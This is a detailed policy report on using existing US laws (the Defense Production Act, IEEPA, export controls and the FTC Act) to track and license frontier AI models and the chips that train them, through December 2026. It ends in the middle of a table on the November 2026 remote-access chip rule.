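# Using Existing US Law to Track and License Frontier AI Models

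## What tracking and licensing mean, and where the power to impose them comes from

Tracking and licensing are two ways for a government to supervise the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The US Congress has not passed a law that lets a federal agency register or license these models. The executive branch has instead used older laws, written mostly for arms production, foreign trade and consumer protection.

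A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at least about as capable as the best now in use. Because that standard changes every few months, legal texts usually rely on the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, which a company can count. A familiar threshold is 10^26 operations. Tracking means any duty that lets the government know who is training, holding or offering a frontier model, such as a duty to join a public registry or to report test results confidentially. Licensing means any rule that forbids an act until the government has approved it. A company with only a reporting duty can carry on once it files its report, but one that needs a license has to wait for a decision and may be refused.

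Either duty can apply at several points in a model's life. The earliest is hardware, meaning the specialized chips and the data centers that house them. Next is training, the long computation that produces the model. Internal use begins when the developer's own staff and software use the trained model, before any outsider has access. Customer access begins when the developer lets customers send requests to a model that stays on its computers. A transfer of weights gives someone else the numbers the model learned in training, which are what they need to run it. Open publication lets anyone download the weights, and a later order cannot recover the copies.

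Proposals to attach such duties to frontier models multiplied in 2023. In May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI efforts above a certain level of capability. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, proposed registration and reporting, and discussed licenses as a way to enforce safety standards. The same month, Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly called for a national registry of large models. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework for an independent body that would register and license developers.

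Three years later, licensing by statute is still a proposal. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills under consideration in December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would let the Commerce Secretary block a release, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Democrats take over both houses in January 2027, but President Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026). A federal regime would therefore have to rest largely on existing laws for some time.

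### From statute to letter

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gave it, so a lawyer checks whether an agency's demand is valid by tracing it back to the words of a statute. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a memorandum of the Institute for Law and AI, traces the reporting duty that President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for in October 2023. The duty rests on section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), which lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Executive Order 13603 delegated that power to the Commerce Department in 2012. Order 14110 told the department to use it on AI developers, and by late January 2024 the department was announcing that it did.

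Some chains are shorter. Congress gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) its powers directly, so no President has to pass them on.

The final link is the legal instrument that applies to the company, which may be a rule that binds everyone it describes. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), an agency normally publishes a draft, takes comments and waits 30 days before a rule takes effect, but export rules often take effect sooner. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export agency, filed a rule on advanced chips on November 16, 2026 and put it into effect three days later. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that the 60-day public comment period began only when the rule was published.

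An agency can also send a demand to chosen companies, as the Commerce Department does when it surveys an industry. The narrowest tool is the is-informed letter, which BIS uses to tell one company that a stated transaction now needs a license. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes the letter BIS sent to the chip designer Nvidia on August 26, 2022, which required Nvidia from that day to have a license to ship certain chips to China and Russia. In June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic received letters that imposed a license requirement on a named model.

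An executive order cannot replace this chain. It directs the people who work for the President, and it can bind a private company only by using a power that the Constitution or a statute already supplies. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills by executive order without authority from Congress. Order 14110 did not name the section of the DPA it relied on, so Bullock and colleagues had to infer section 705 from the order's wording and from remarks by the Commerce Secretary.

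A recent order shows what an executive order can do without such a statute behind it. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The text printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* cites only the Constitution and the laws in general. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order changes no statute, places no obligation on private parties and carries no penalty. For now, the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one, and agencies need not change earlier regulations or contracts. Anyone searching federal documents has to search for both terms, since BIS (2026) wrote of "super intelligence (SI) chips" when it announced its November chip rule.

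On the same day, the President and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of promises about internal controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary, but Arnold & Porter warn that a signatory that breaks its promises may face a claim for unfair or deceptive practices or, if its shares trade publicly, an action for misleading investors. Both would rest on older consumer protection and securities statutes.

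### The statutes and the agency that matter most

Congress passed the DPA in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the President direct industry and demand information from it for the national defense, a term Congress has repeatedly broadened. Title I lets him prioritize government contracts and allocate scarce materials, Title III lets him subsidize production, and Title VII covers information gathering and voluntary agreements between companies. The act lapses unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records an extension from January 30 to September 30, 2026, so a demand under section 705 after that date would require another renewal.

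The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the President investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or national. He must first declare a national emergency whose source lies wholly or substantially abroad. The act exempts "informational materials". Bullock and colleagues noted in 2024 that it was unclear whether this exemption covers model weights.

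The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorizes export controls on goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) implement it, chiefly through a list of more than 3,000 items that need a license for some or all destinations. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export, even in California. The regulations generally don't cover anything already "published", including open-source software.

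BIS runs the EAR and also surveys industry under the DPA, so it has both the strongest licensing tool and the strongest tracking tool. When Bullock and colleagues wrote, however, its most recent assessment of the American AI sector was from 1994.

### The question the Institute for Law and AI asked

Bullock and colleagues asked how much of a full supervisory regime for frontier AI the government could build without Congress. The regime would track and license the hardware for frontier systems, track and license the creation of those systems, and license their "proliferation", meaning their spread beyond the developer. They concluded that existing law could support parts of this regime, with qualifications, but that a complete one would almost certainly need new legislation. They also thought that, in the vast majority of cases, a President should not create a licensing program for a transformative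 technology without Congress.

They ranked the candidates in eleven groups. The DPA came first, then export controls, emergency powers (with IEEPA well ahead of a never-used clause of the Communications Act of 1934), conditions on federal funding, and the FTC's consumer protection powers. The lower half was more speculative:

- review of foreign investment by an interagency committee known as CFIUS;
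- the Atomic Energy Act, on the theory that a capable model might work out secret weapons data for itself;
- copyright law, since a judgment against a developer could halt large training runs for a while;
- antitrust law, where a promise not to prosecute would let companies agree on safety standards or pauses;
- the statutes against biological and chemical weapons;
- the program that controls dangerous pathogens.

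The ranking measures how relevant each power is and how likely the government is to use it, not how it would fare in court. Bullock and colleagues decline to estimate that because too much depends on the details of each rule. They also deliberately included powers they thought unlikely to be used. Their summary table labels Title I of the DPA "reasonably likely" to serve, but they write that its boldest use, allocating chips only to developers who meet licensing requirements, would be unprecedentedly aggressive and is unlikely.

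Their forecast for export controls has held up best, at least for hardware, where licensing has grown. They expected the government to use these controls in new ways soon, and in January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and put a control on model weights. That May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a November 2026 rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and removed the control on weights, but added license requirements for chips bound for data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China.

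The three aims also leave a gap that mattered less in 2024. None of them is a good fit for a model that its developer runs in-house for months, because internal use is neither creation nor proliferation. The SAFE AI draft would cover such a model by having government evaluators test models before internal as well as external deployment.

In the table below, T stands for tracking, L for licensing and S for stopping an act by seizure or court order. A question mark means the reach is arguable, and a blank means there is no evident use. The sorting follows Bullock and colleagues' reasoning where they give it, but splits their three aims into the six points described above. The DPA rows apply only while that act is in force.

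| Power | Hardware | Training | Internal use | Customer access | Transfer of weights | Open publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA section 705 (reports) | T? | T | T | | T | |
| DPA Title I (priorities and allocations) | L? | L? | | | | |
| ECRA and the EAR (exports, foreign nationals) | L | L? | L? | L? | L | |
| IEEPA (foreign transactions) | L? | T | | L? | L? | |
| Federal contract conditions (contractors only) | T | L? | L? | L? | L? | L? |
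| FTC Act (studies and lawsuits) | | T | | S? | | S? |
| Communications Act (closing facilities in an emergency) | S? | S? | S? | S? | | |
| Atomic Energy Act (nuclear weapons data) | | L? | | L? | L? | L? |
| Biological and chemical weapons statutes | | S? | | S? | | S? |

Every L in the columns for training and open publication has a question mark. The firm licensing power comes from export controls, which apply to cross-border transfers and foreign persons, and a company that trains a model in Texas and sells it to customers in Ohio involves neither. Contract conditions could reach that company, but only if it wants federal money. Stretching one of the other statutes to cover it would invite a challenge under the major questions doctrine, by which the Supreme Court requires clear authorization from Congress when an agency claims power of great economic or political weight. That is the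 main reason the memorandum's "no" has lasted.

### Dates, October 2023 to December 2026

- **October 17, 2023:** BIS announces controls on two chips that Nvidia had redesigned to comply with earlier limits.
- **October 30, 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- **January 29, 2024:** The Commerce Department proposes that cloud providers identify their foreign customers.
- **July 2024:** The Institute for Law and AI publishes its memorandum.
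- **January 2025:** BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule; President Trump takes office and revokes Order 14110.
- **May 2025:** BIS says that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule.
- **December 2025:** Congress extends the DPA to September 30, 2026.
- **June 2, 2026:** President Trump signs an executive order on agreed reviews of models before release.
- **June 2026:** Anthropic receives letters that require a license for a named model.
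- **September 29, 2026:** President Trump signs Order 14434 and, with six companies, the White House Accord.
- **September 30, 2026:** The December 2025 extension of the DPA runs out.
- **November 3, 2026:** Democrats win both houses of Congress, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate by the count of Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
- **November 19, 2026:** The BIS rule on remote access to advanced chips takes effect.
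- **Early December 2026:** The White House's SI Force gives frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues report.

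## Requiring developers to report what they train

The government's firmest licensing powers don't cover a company that trains a frontier model in the United States and sells it only to American customers. But the government can still require the company to report what it is doing, mainly under section 705 of the DPA. In January 2024, the Commerce Department used that section to conduct a mandatory survey of frontier developers. BIS then proposed to turn the survey into quarterly reporting, but had not finalized the proposal when President Trump revoked the order behind it.

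### What section 705 allows

Section 705 of the DPA, titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, lets the President obtain information from "any person". He can use regulations, subpoenas, or simply a survey form. He may require reports, make a company keep records, inspect its books and premises, and take sworn testimony. The demand must be "necessary or appropriate", in his discretion, to administering or enforcing the DPA. In 2003 Congress specified that this authority includes obtaining information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

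Before anyone sends a demand, a competent official has to define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government has to make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already holds adequate data.

A person who willfully fails to comply commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to one year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, so the main incentives to comply are the prison term and the courts' powers. If a company defies a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to enforce it, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. Section 706 also lets the government seek an injunction against violations of the act. These measures can force a developer to report, but section 705 doesn't let an official halt a training run because the answers are alarming.

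A company can ask for the information it reports to be kept confidential. Officials then may not disclose it unless the President determines that withholding it would harm the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same penalties as a company that refuses to answer. Section 705 is therefore a good basis for a confidential register of frontier models, but not for a public one.

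The Commerce Department holds this power under Executive Order 13603 and has delegated it to BIS. The bureau ordinarily uses it to survey an industry once, often at the request of the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security or NASA. Most of the questions concern staffing, suppliers, finances, production, research and exports. On November 16, 2026, for example, Newsroom America carried an announcement that BIS and the Department of War would survey about 500 manufacturing entities to learn what was holding back additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) among defense suppliers.

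### The order of 2023 and the proposed rule of 2024

Section 4.2(a) of Executive Order 14110 required the Secretary of Commerce to collect a different kind of information, on an ongoing basis, from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or had shown an intent to. The order defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model counted even if it had safeguards against misuse. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) predicted that the requirement would apply to OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

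These companies had to report their current and planned training, who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected the training and the weights from theft or tampering. They also had to report the results of any red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things, but the order did not require them to run such tests. Separately, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power, whether or not they trained models on it.

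The order set provisional thresholds for reporting and required the department to update them. The requirement covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. It covered a computing cluster if the machines were connected by fast networking and had a combined theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations a second.

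BIS sent its survey on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. It published a proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), in the Federal Register on September 11, 2024. The proposed rule kept the 10^26 and 10^20 thresholds and left biological models to a separate survey. It raised the networking speed that defines a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the order's requirement that the machines be in a single data center.

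The trigger was also simpler than in the order. A company would have had to notify BIS of any training run above 10^26 operations, without first judging whether the model was dangerous. The duty would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the country. It would also have covered universities and nonprofit research centers.

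| Step for the company | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify BIS by email of runs and clusters planned for the next six months | April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15 |
| Answer the questions that BIS sends back | 30 days |
| Complete an incomplete filing | 14 days |
| Answer follow-up questions | 7 days, unless BIS grants more time |
| Confirm that there is nothing to report | Each quarter, for seven quarters after the last notification |

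When BIS published the proposal, it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them large technology firms, and that reporting would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. Split evenly among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. Some commenters wanted BIS to require more. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for*, a submission from the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry (2024) asked for broader quarterly reports on tests and safety practices, a confidential channel for workers at the companies, and a registry of chips.

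### How long a reportable run takes

A cluster at the computing threshold can reach the training threshold within weeks. At full speed, a cluster that performs 10^20 operations a second needs 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach 10^26 operations. No real training run keeps every chip fully busy. At 40% utilization, the same cluster needs 2,500,000 seconds, or about 29 days.

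Nvidia rates its H100, the standard training chip when BIS wrote the proposal, at about 989 trillion operations a second for 16-bit numbers. Like the proposed rule, that figure excludes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic. At that rate, a cluster would need about 101,000 H100s to reach the threshold. The chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so about 51,000 would be enough if BIS counted 8-bit operations instead. The proposal referred only to the "theoretical maximum" for AI training and did not specify a number format, so BIS would have had to decide which format to use.

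A cluster too small to meet the hardware threshold can still train a reportable model. For example, 25,000 H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization would pass the model threshold of 10^26 operations in about 117 days.

These times are short compared with the reporting calendar. Suppose a company with a threshold cluster decides to train a model and starts the run on April 16, the day after a notification is due. At 40% utilization, the run would finish around May 15, but BIS would not hear of it until July 15 and might not get detailed answers until mid-August. Few companies plan a run of this size so quickly, and the duty to report plans six months ahead would catch most runs in time. But if the aim is to warn the government before a model exists, requiring notice within days of the decision to train would work better than a quarterly deadline.

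### What the revocation left standing

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148. Three days later, Executive Order 14179 directed officials to review what agencies had done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new administration's policy. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, listed the proposed reporting rule as not finalized in November 2024, and BIS did not complete it before the revocation. No company therefore ever owed a quarterly report under the rule, and the government got only the information in the January 2024 survey from section 4.2(a).

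The revocation removed the President's instruction to collect these reports but left section 705 and the delegation in Order 13603 in place, so BIS could survey frontier developers again without a new executive order on AI. It could define a scope and purpose, confirm that no other agency has the data, and send the questions, much as it does for 3D printing. Reviving the quarterly rule would require more, because the proposal cited Order 14110 as part of its legal authority and took its list of topics from that order.

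### Objections to using the act this way

Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some industry lobbyists questioned whether the DPA could support the reporting duty. Nobody had sued by July 2024, when Bullock and colleagues reviewed the arguments in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, and the order was revoked six months later. The question remains open for any future attempt to base such a duty on the DPA.

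One complaint was that the DPA is about production, not restriction. This is a weak argument against section 705, since a duty to report restricts nothing and the section expressly covers studies of industry. BIS also tied its questions to production in the Federal Register. It argued that makers of aircraft, radar and security software already use AI models, so the government needs to know how many companies can supply them, whether the models are reliable and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them.

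The link is weaker for some of the test results. BIS wanted to know whether a model made it easier to build biological weapons or could copy itself. It reasoned that the government could use the answers to decide whether to invest in defenses against such models. That is a possible reading of the act, whose definition of national defense includes homeland security. But a developer could argue that BIS was really regulating product safety, and I expect a court would find that argument harder to dismiss than a complaint about counting chips.

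Critics also pointed out that AI was not a national emergency, but Section 705 does not require one, and Title I of the act does not require a declared emergency. In June, Davidson's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed requiring a declared emergency or disaster before the President uses Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, but not before he uses it to prioritize contracts. Bullock and colleagues consider both the production argument and the emergency argument legally dubious.

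They take the lack of an end date more seriously. Earlier surveys recorded the state of an industry at one moment, whereas Order 14110 called for reports on an "ongoing basis". They also note that President George H. W. Bush objected in 1992 even to ordinary peacetime surveys under section 705, which he saw as an intrusion into the lives of Americans who own and work in businesses. Congress answered part of that objection in 2003, when it wrote industry studies into the section. The government can also point out that section 705 mentions "reports" and record-keeping, and sets no limit on how often the government may request information.

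Even so, a study normally ends, and officials are supposed to define its scope before they begin. Under the proposed rule, a company could stop filing only after seven quarters with nothing to report, and a leading developer would never go that long. A reporting requirement with a fixed term, and a new statement of purpose at each renewal, would be closer to what BIS has done before and easier to defend. It would not resolve the separate First Amendment claim that forced reports are compelled speech.

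These arguments reflect a wider unease about the act. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes it as a general-purpose tool that administrations of both parties use under an ever-expanding definition of national defense. Recent spending supports his description. According to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), the Trump administration announced $42 million in October for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, and up to $50 million for power transmission in Virginia and West Virginia. A government lawyer could cite this practice to show that presidents read "national defense" broadly. It is weaker support for compulsory reports, because a company that receives a subsidy has no reason to challenge that reading in court.

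### Whether the act is in force

The DPA was in force at the start of December 2026, under an extension that ends on December 11. Its 2019 renewal expired on September 30, 2025, and most of the act lapsed. Inside Government Contracts (2025) reported that the lapse left the status of the powers to prioritize contracts and finance production uncertain, and was already having practical effects. Congress revived the act that November until January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, and then extended it to September 30, 2026.

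A stopgap funding law that President Trump signed in early September extended the DPA most recently. An August 2 draft, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), changed the DPA's expiry date from September 30 to December 11. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defense production among the authorities the signed law extended. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) predicted that Congress would choose between a large year-end package, another short extension and a mixture of the two. The annual defense authorization act, which carried one of the earlier DPA extensions, was also on the agenda.

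It is unclear how a lapse of the act would affect section 705. The President's power under the section lasts while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". Read alone, those words would let BIS keep demanding reports until late 2028 if the act expired on December 11. But section 705 is itself subject to the expiry clause, as an editorial note in the U.S. Code indicates. The Congressional Research Service lists four provisions that outlast the act, and section 705 is not among them.

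A company could therefore argue that the two-year period disappears along with the section that contains it. The government would answer that this reading leaves the two-year phrase with no effect, which courts try to avoid. The company could reply that the government is adding a fifth exception to a list of four. A developer resisting a demand during a lapse would have a respectable case. It would be less likely to escape punishment for ignoring an earlier demand, because section 706 preserves prosecutions for offenses committed before the power ended.

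Short extensions cause problems even if Congress always renews the statute on time. The current extension lasts 72 days, which is shorter than one quarterly reporting period under BIS's proposed rule. BIS could send a survey and collect the answers within 30 days, but writing a rule, taking comments and running a permanent reporting system would be much harder under a statute that may expire before the next filing is due.

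### The Federal Trade Commission's power to demand reports

The FTC has a similar power that does not expire. Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets it order companies to file reports or answer questions in writing about their business, conduct, practices and management. The commission can do this for a general study, without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. It can require answers under oath, and a company that fails to file after notice owes a penalty for each day of delay.

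The commission has already used section 6(b) on the AI industry. In January 2024 it sent orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about investments and partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. It could use similar orders to ask which models a company is training, how much computing power it uses and what it has found in safety tests.

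Section 6(b) may be the easier tool for a one-time study of the leading developers. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency generally needs approval from the White House budget office to put identical questions to ten or more respondents, so the FTC can question nine companies without that approval. BIS planned to rely on an approval it already held for industry surveys. The FTC also doesn't need to connect its questions to national defense.

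Section 705 goes further in other respects. It covers any person, while the FTC generally lacks authority over true nonprofits (including many universities), banks, and some other businesses. Section 705 also allows inspections, which section 6(b) does not. The FTC's purpose is to study commerce and protect consumers, so detailed questions about weapons capabilities or the physical security of model weights would fit its mission less well. The FTC may publish what it learns, except for trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

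In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers (Reuters, 2026, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*). That does not establish which legal authority the FTC is using. Section 6(b) lets it require companies to answer questions for a study. Civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas, are used to investigate possible violations, such as unfair or deceptive practices, and the answers could lead to a lawsuit.

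## Tracking computing power through cloud providers and data centers

A frontier training run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months, and that many chips are harder to hide than a training plan. They need a building and a large power supply, and the developer has to buy or rent them from a small number of companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for training, a single Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of the advanced ones, and a handful of cloud providers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out much of the computing power that developers don't own. With records from these companies, a regulator could spot preparations for a frontier model without relying on the developer to report them.

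A cloud provider knows who is renting its chips, how many and for how long, but it often can't tell whether the customer is training a new model or running an old one. Its records also wouldn't show what the model can do. Tracking computing power is therefore mainly useful for identifying whom to question.

The US government has tried to track computing power under two statutes. In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to make American cloud providers identify their foreign customers. In November 2026, it used the Export Control Reform Act to control chips in foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies. Neither measure covers an American developer that trains on its own chips in the United States.

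### What IEEPA allows

To use IEEPA, the President must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad to national security, foreign policy or the economy. He can then investigate or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The power to investigate can support tracking, and the power to prohibit can support licensing. The Treasury already runs sanctions this way, by banning dealings with a target and then licensing the ones it wants to allow. A willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, compared with $10,000 and one year under the DPA.

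Presidents declare these emergencies often. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* counted 71 declarations under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, 65 of which relied solely or mainly on IEEPA. The Supreme Court ruled on IEEPA's limits in 2026, in a dispute over tariffs, but tracking cloud customers is closer than tariffs are to how presidents have traditionally used the law.

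The requirement of a foreign interest is a bigger obstacle to supervising American developers. Bullock and colleagues suggest that the government could require an American developer to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad, or a foreign developer to meet security standards before selling in the United States. Both cases involve a foreign party, which a purely domestic sale usually lacks.

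A government lawyer could argue that the developer's chips came from Taiwan, so buying them was a foreign transaction. But the emergency must also concern a threat from abroad, and the danger that an American company will build a harmful model in Texas doesn't fit well. The danger that foreign spies will steal the model fits better, though it would be a stronger basis for security rules than for a license to train.

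IEEPA also exempts some transactions that involve foreigners. The President can't use it to regulate personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format. In 2020, federal judges relied on the exemption for informational materials to block restrictions on the video app TikTok. That exemption is a weaker objection to checks on cloud customers, because a provider that rents out processors is selling computing time rather than content. It would give a developer a better argument against a ban on sending a chatbot's answers abroad.

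### The 2024 proposal for cloud providers

The January 2024 proposal rested on three executive orders. President Obama's Order 13694 of April 1, 2015, declared an emergency over cyberattacks from abroad. President Trump's Order 13984 of January 19, 2021, told the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers, because attackers were renting American servers to hide their activity. President Biden's Order 14110 of October 2023 added a requirement to report foreign customers who train large AI models.

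The proposal applied to "infrastructure as a service", the part of the cloud business that rents out processing, storage and networking on demand. Under the proposed rule, each American provider would have had to:

- write and follow a customer identification program;
- verify the identity of foreign customers, and keep the information it collected about them;
- make sure that foreign companies reselling its services did the same;
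- report any transaction with a foreign person that could result in the training of a capable AI model that someone could use for malicious cyber activity.

Under the proposal, if a company in Brazil had rented thousands of chips from an American provider to train a large model, the provider would have checked the company's identity when it opened the account. Once the provider knew that the rental could produce a model covered by the rule, it would have told BIS. The company could have continued without approval, so this part of the proposal provided for tracking rather than licensing. The 2021 order also called for the Commerce Department to have the power to restrict or ban accounts, but only those held by particular foreign persons or opened from particular countries.

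The rule would not have required a provider to report an American company renting the same chips. The provider would still have had to ask that company for some evidence of its identity, because providers can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them.

BIS had not finalized the proposal when President Trump revoked Order 14110, and no final rule appears to have followed. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports on AI training but left in place the 2021 order on identity checks, which Trump had signed. In June 2025 he amended the 2015 order and kept its emergency in effect. The government therefore still has a basis for finalizing the identity-check rule. Its best way to revive the training reports would be to issue a new order, though it could also argue that IEEPA and the existing emergency are enough.

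### Why BIS turned to foreign data centers

Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced American chips rented them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on China. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

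It was unclear whether the export rules allowed this. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that a company providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because it sent the user no goods, software or technology. But since November 17, 2023, section 744.23 of the EAR had required a license to export advanced chips "for an entity" based in China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026 that this requirement also covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. In the same guidance, BIS said genuine data center operators could keep using chips already in service until further notice, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

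BIS had also started to consider remote users when licensing direct sales. In January, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made licenses for some chips bound for China conditional on customer checks to prevent unauthorized remote access.

### How the November 2026 rule works

The main addition in the November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, is section 744.24 of the EAR. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data center if the supplier knows the center provides or will provide companies from restricted countries with more than 12,000,000 units of "aggregate total processing performance." Total processing performance (TPP) is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power, and the aggregate is the sum for a group of chips.

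A company counts as restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Computing power rented through an intermediary still counts toward the threshold, for example when a Singaporean company uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

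An operator also cannot stay under the limit by spreading the chips over several buildings. BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and workloads as a single system, even if their only link is digital. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators and remain below the threshold at each one. But if it used those chips together to train a single model, BIS could argue that the sites had become linked.

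BIS expects the supplier to obtain information about how the data center checks its own customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. The supplier must be able to show BIS these records but doesn't have to file them routinely, so BIS won't get a complete register of cloud customers from these checks.

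The duties continue after delivery. If a data center in Malaysia starts renting enough capacity to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as a new "transfer (in-country)" that needs authorization, even though no chip has moved. WilmerHale notes that this applies to any operator holding the chips, including data centers run by American companies.

The rule exempts computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that ranks products in an online shop, if the supplier files a report with BIS. Systems that generate text, images or software don't qualify. BIS will decide other license applications under section 744.24 case by case. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), direct sales to restricted countries generally face a presumption of denial, except for some lower-performance chips going to China and Macau. A Chinese company may therefore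 have a better chance of renting a powerful chip abroad than of importing one.

Data centers that already supplied a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect on November 19, to obtain a license if they want to continue. A&O Shearman notes that the rule doesn't define "significant volume", although 12,000,000 TPP is a reasonable guess. Legal 500 notes that the rule also doesn't specify what happens to an operator that applies but doesn't get a license in time.

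According to Holland & Knight, BIS now reads the 2023 control as having always covered chips exported for a data center where a restricted company remotely uses more than half of the total computing power. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to disclose the violation themselves, so the 90 days do not excuse past violations.

BIS also added a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a heightened risk that buyers will divert chips to prohibited users. The requirement applies to shipments of any size to these countries. Legal 500 estimates that it raises the number of countries where shipments generally need a license from about 40 to about 45.

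Recipients in the five countries are exempt if they or their ultimate parents are headquartered in the United States, but the supplier must then send BIS monthly reports. According to another National Law Review article (2026), these must identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any other end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) gives December 1, 2026, as the due date for the first reports.

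| Part of the rule | Who must act | Duty | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
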